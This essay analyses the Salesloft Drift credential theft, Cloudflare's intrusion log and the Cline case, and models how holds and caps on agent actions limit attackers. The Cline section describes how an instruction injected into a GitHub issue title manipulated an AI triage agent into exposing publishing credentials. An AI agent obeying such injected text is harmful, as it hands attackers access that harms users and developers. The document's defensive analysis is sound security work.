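Drift belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, which hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Over the next three months the attackers used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, to download code and look for secrets. They later got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens, though Salesloft does not say when.

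The attackers then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google's threat intelligence group. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

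| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| March to June | The attackers use Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 August | Earliest known exports from Salesforce |
| 9 August | The attackers read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last known exports |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning |
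| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens, and Salesforce disables its connection to Drift |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The revocation on 20 August ended the attackers' access to Salesforce data, but they may already have had what they wanted, since the last known exports were two days earlier. Revocation was also incomplete at first. Salesloft said that day that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but eight days later Google found that the attackers had stolen email tokens too. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, but Salesloft does not say what the attackers did in the last two weeks of that period.

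The first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) says the company's own security teams detected the unusual activity, which may have exposed data from "a small number" of customers. That is hard to reconcile with Google's figure of 700 companies, unless most of them lost no data.

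### Five days inside one company's records

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and published a log of what the attackers did in its Salesforce account (Cloudflare, 2025). They logged in at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the next day and a half they listed the kinds of record the account held, counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up the system's limits on how much data they could take. Then they stayed away for about two days.

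On 17 August, 109 hours after gaining access, the attackers exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare did not know about the intrusion until Salesforce and Salesloft reported it to the company on 23 August.

If Salesforce had held every large export for one day, this one would have been released on 18 August, two days before the revocation. With a four-day hold, the export would still have been in the queue on 20 August, and revocation could have stopped it. But attackers who knew about the hold could have requested the export when they first logged in, and then the hold would have had to last more than a week.

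### A takeover of a coding tool's agent in 2026

In another theft of credentials, the attacker probably did manipulate an agent. The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, added an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone could use such a report to inject instructions into the agent and eventually obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He reported this on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day.

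Cline also tried to revoke the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong token. On 17 February someone used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an outside monitoring system detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. Cline took about eight hours to withdraw it, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time.

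Khan had seen signs of tampering in Cline's publishing system between 31 January and 3 February. If the attacker took the token then, he kept it for at least two weeks, including eight days after Khan's article had given Cline good reason to cancel it. Khan was not certain that the attacker had got in through the agent, but *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the theft to an injected instruction in the title of a problem report. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, so the attacker may have wanted attention more than money. An attacker seeking profit might have acted sooner.

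### What can hurry a remote attacker

A remote attacker's main reason to hurry is that the owner may notice him and revoke his access. The owner has to do both to stop him. Cline knew about its problem on 9 February, but the token still worked, so the attacker lost nothing by waiting. After the Drift theft, Salesloft could revoke the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves. An attacker could use each stolen key until the customer cancelled it.

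Access can also expire even if nobody notices a theft. Larsen and colleagues advised Salesforce customers to set session timeouts, which limit how long a hijacked session lasts. Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week, so a secret stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. But some of Drift's tokens were refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so short sessions alone would not have locked the thieves out.

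Software patches put pressure on attackers who have found a flaw but have not yet used it, though attackers often seem to act before a patch is released. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, estimates that attackers exploit flaws an average of seven days before the patch comes out (Kutscher, 2026). Patching also does not remove an attacker who already has a working credential.

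A rival may get to the same money first, or may be careless and cause the owner to shut everyone out. There is little evidence of how much this worries attackers. The closest figure is about partners, not rivals. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and attributes the drop to preparation rather than haste, since the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

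Some stolen goods also lose value with time. News of a merger is worthless to a trader once it is announced, as is a password once its owner changes it, but a list of customers' addresses stays useful for years. The Drift attackers mainly wanted passwords and keys, so they had reason to use them before the owners found out. Cloudflare found 104 of its customers' access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all within about twelve days of the theft, with no sign that anyone had misused them.

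### How long intruders stay undetected

Investigators call the time an intruder goes undetected "dwell time". In Mandiant's 2025 investigations the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Some intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program they hide on network equipment, went undetected for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they can no longer tell how the intruder got in.

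Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median largely to a group of intruders who stay hidden for a long time, often in equipment that lacks the usual monitoring. Over the same period, victims got better at detecting intrusions themselves, finding the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

These figures exclude undetected intruders, so true dwell times are probably longer. They also cover intrusions of every kind, and Kutscher gives no separate figure for attacks on AI agents. In the Drift case, Salesloft noticed the attackers 151 days after they first got in, but only 12 days after the first known export. The shorter period is more relevant to a hold, because a hold starts when the attacker requests the harmful action.

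### Whether AI speeds up attackers or defenders

Attackers with AI can now work very fast. In September 2026 Google described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours (Riley, 2026, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*). A later campaign took more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days (Fadilpašić, 2026, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*).

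The fastest example is an attack on a client of David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who described it on CNN. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* summarises his account, in which more than 30 types of AI agent examined the company's systems, got in with valid credentials, stole data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. He said staff noticed about four and a half hours later, when systems began to fail.

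Defenders also use AI. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used an open model to investigate after AI agents broke into it in July 2026, according to its report *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The model helped the company reconstruct the attack, which is different from noticing one in progress.

None of these accounts compares the same attack or investigation with and without AI. Kutscher also wrote that AI had not directly caused the breaches of 2025, most of which came from human mistakes and badly run systems. Still, the evidence that attackers finish sooner is much stronger than the evidence that defenders notice them sooner. If an attack takes 14 minutes, a daily check of the logs comes too late, and a hold on the most harmful actions could give defenders time to notice. The hold would work only if defenders could detect the attack by something other than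 its damage. Kennedy's client noticed the attack because the encryption had broken its systems, so a hold on the encryption would have delayed the warning too.

### A simple model of a hold

The following model is our own. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to request an action that is worth *L* to him, such as a payment, and the company holds it for *d* days. Let μ be the daily hazard that someone notices and cancels it. If we divide the hold into *n* short periods, the action survives each one with probability 1 − μd/n. It survives all of them with probability (1 − μd/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−μd) as the periods get shorter. The attacker can therefore expect

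L × e^(−μd)

In this model, unlike the one of the Italian bank robbers, the attacker risks only *L* and has little added fear of prison. He then loses about μ times the action's remaining value for each further day he waits.

Mandiant's medians give a rough idea of realistic hazards. If the hazard is constant, it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median time before someone notices. The table shows how much of the attacker's expected gain a hold removes.

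| Daily hazard μ | Median time before someone notices | 1-day hold | 7-day hold | 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 days | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 14 days (all Mandiant cases) | 5% | 29% | 77% |
| 0.006 | 122 days (espionage and IT workers) | 0.6% | 4% | 16% |
| 0 | Nobody ever notices | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At Mandiant's overall median, a one-day hold is worth little unless someone is reviewing the queue, which would raise μ well above 0.05.

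A hold is also unlikely to deter an attacker whose costs are low. Suppose a successful attack is worth €10,000 and costs €50 to attempt. At μ = 0.1, the attacker would expect to profit unless the hold lasted more than 53 days, and a company could hardly delay its own payments that long.

Some companies require a person's approval instead of a fixed wait. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* records that in August 2025 the company began requiring human confirmation before its own AI agents could reset a password, cancel an order or change a customer's contact details, because of the risk of prompt injection. If nobody reviews a request, this rule blocks the action, while a delay would only postpone it. The rule would not have hindered the Drift attackers, because they used the tokens directly rather than through an agent.

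### Adding a cap

Now suppose the company also limits the total it releases to *C* a day. The attacker requests *C* every day, and each request waits one day. He gets the first payment if nobody has noticed him after one day, the second if nobody has noticed after two, and so on. His expected total is

C × e^(−μ) + C × e^(−2μ) + C × e^(−3μ) + … = C / (e^μ − 1)

At μ = 0.1 this is about 9.5*C*. The formula assumes that the company cancels everything in the queue and revokes his access once it notices him.

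If a company's agent can pay from an account holding €100,000, an attacker facing a one-day hold and no cap would request everything at once and expect to get about €90,500. With the same hold and a cap of €1,000 a day, he would expect about €9,500. The cap provides nearly all of the protection, because with the cap alone he would expect only €1,000 more.

A daily cap limits what an attacker can take in a day, even if he is patient or has prepared for weeks. But if the cap renews every day and nobody is watching (μ = 0), he would empty the account in 100 days. At the hazard that corresponds to Mandiant's espionage median, he would expect to take about 176*C* if the account held enough. A fixed total, such as €5,000 until a person authorises more, limits the loss even at μ = 0.

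The cap also has to be low compared with the amount of data there is to steal. The attackers in Cloudflare's account checked Salesforce's limits on data requests before their export, and still took all the support cases in under four minutes. Suppose a chat agent normally reads 200 support cases a day and the company caps it at 500. Someone with its token would need 200 days to copy 100,000 cases. But the agent would stop working if it hit the limit on an exceptionally busy day, so somebody has to be able to raise the cap, and an attacker may try to impersonate that person.

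### Splitting an attack

An attacker can weaken a cap by spreading his requests over many accounts or agents. If he controls ten agents with a cap of *C* each, and the company must discover each one separately, he expects to take ten times as much as from one, or 95*C* at μ = 0.1. He may do better still by staying well below each agent's cap, because small requests look ordinary and lower the hazard.

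The result reverses if noticing one agent leads the company to stop all ten. The hazards then add up to 1 a day, which means a 63% chance that someone notices on any given day, and his expected total is

10 × C / (e^(10μ) − 1)

or about 5.8*C*, less than he would get from a single agent. The hold matters more here than it did with one agent. Without it, the first ten payments would leave before anyone had a chance to notice, and he would expect 15.8*C*.

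Drift gave the attackers access to hundreds of separate companies. A cap at each company would have limited that company's loss, but the attackers could still have taken the capped amount from every one. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke all the Salesforce tokens together, which is the kind of linked response that makes it risky to split a theft across many targets, but they didn't do so until twelve days after the exports began. A company can avoid much of the problem by putting the cap on the bank account or database instead of on each agent that uses it.

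### When the assumptions fail

The hazard is unlikely to stay constant. If it changes, the attacker expects *L* × e^(−H), where *H* is the sum of the daily hazards during the hold. An attacker who knows the office hours can make his request on a Friday evening. If nobody works at the weekend, the hazard is zero on Saturday and Sunday, and a 48-hour hold doesn't reduce what he expects to get. Companies could count holds in working hours instead. Publicity can also raise the hazard suddenly, since one victim's discovery may lead hundreds of other companies to check their own logs.

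The hazard also differs between attackers, and this matters more for long holds. Suppose half of them face a hazard of 0.2 and the other half know how to avoid being noticed. The average is 0.1, as in the first row of the table, but a seven-day hold now removes 38% of the expected gain instead of 50%, and a 30-day hold removes 50% instead of 95%. Holds longer than that remove almost nothing more, because only the unnoticed attackers are left. Mandiant's medians of 14 and 122 days suggest that real attackers vary like this. A daily cap has the same weakness. Over a year, the attackers who face a hazard would expect to gain about 4.5*C* each, and the others 365*C*.

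A hold deters an attacker even less when he has many targets. The campaign Fadilpašić described attacked an average of 1,900 servers a day, and a program working at that rate can leave requests waiting at all of them. If holds halve the attacker's expected gain from each target, he can make up the difference by attacking twice as many. Holds are still worthwhile for the companies that use them, because each company loses less even if the attacker is no worse off.

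Data theft is harder to fit into the model because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A hold has to come before the data leave, but an agent that answers customers' questions cannot wait a day to read a record. Holds work better for bulk exports, combined with a cap on ordinary reading. Detecting a theft afterwards still helps somewhat if the data include credentials. Cloudflare could not undo the theft of its support cases, but it disabled the 104 tokens in them.

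Finally, some attackers do fear arrest. Let *p* be the chance that the police catch an attacker once someone notices the held action, and *D* the sum he would pay to avoid prison. His expected gain becomes

L × e^(−μd) − (1 − e^(−μd)) × p × D

Suppose *L* is €10,000, μ is 0.1 and the hold lasts seven days. For *D*, we can use the figure of about €215,000 from the Italian bank robbers, though hackers may well value their freedom differently. If *p* is 0.1%, the attacker expects about €4,860, compared with €4,970 if he had no fear of arrest. If *p* is above about 4.6%, he expects to lose by trying, and the hold can deter him.

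The Drift attackers were probably well below that threshold. They hid their location with Tor, an anonymising network, and Google and Cloudflare knew them only by the companies' own code names. An employee who misuses the company's own agent is in a very different position, because his name is on the account and he has to come back to work while the payment is pending.
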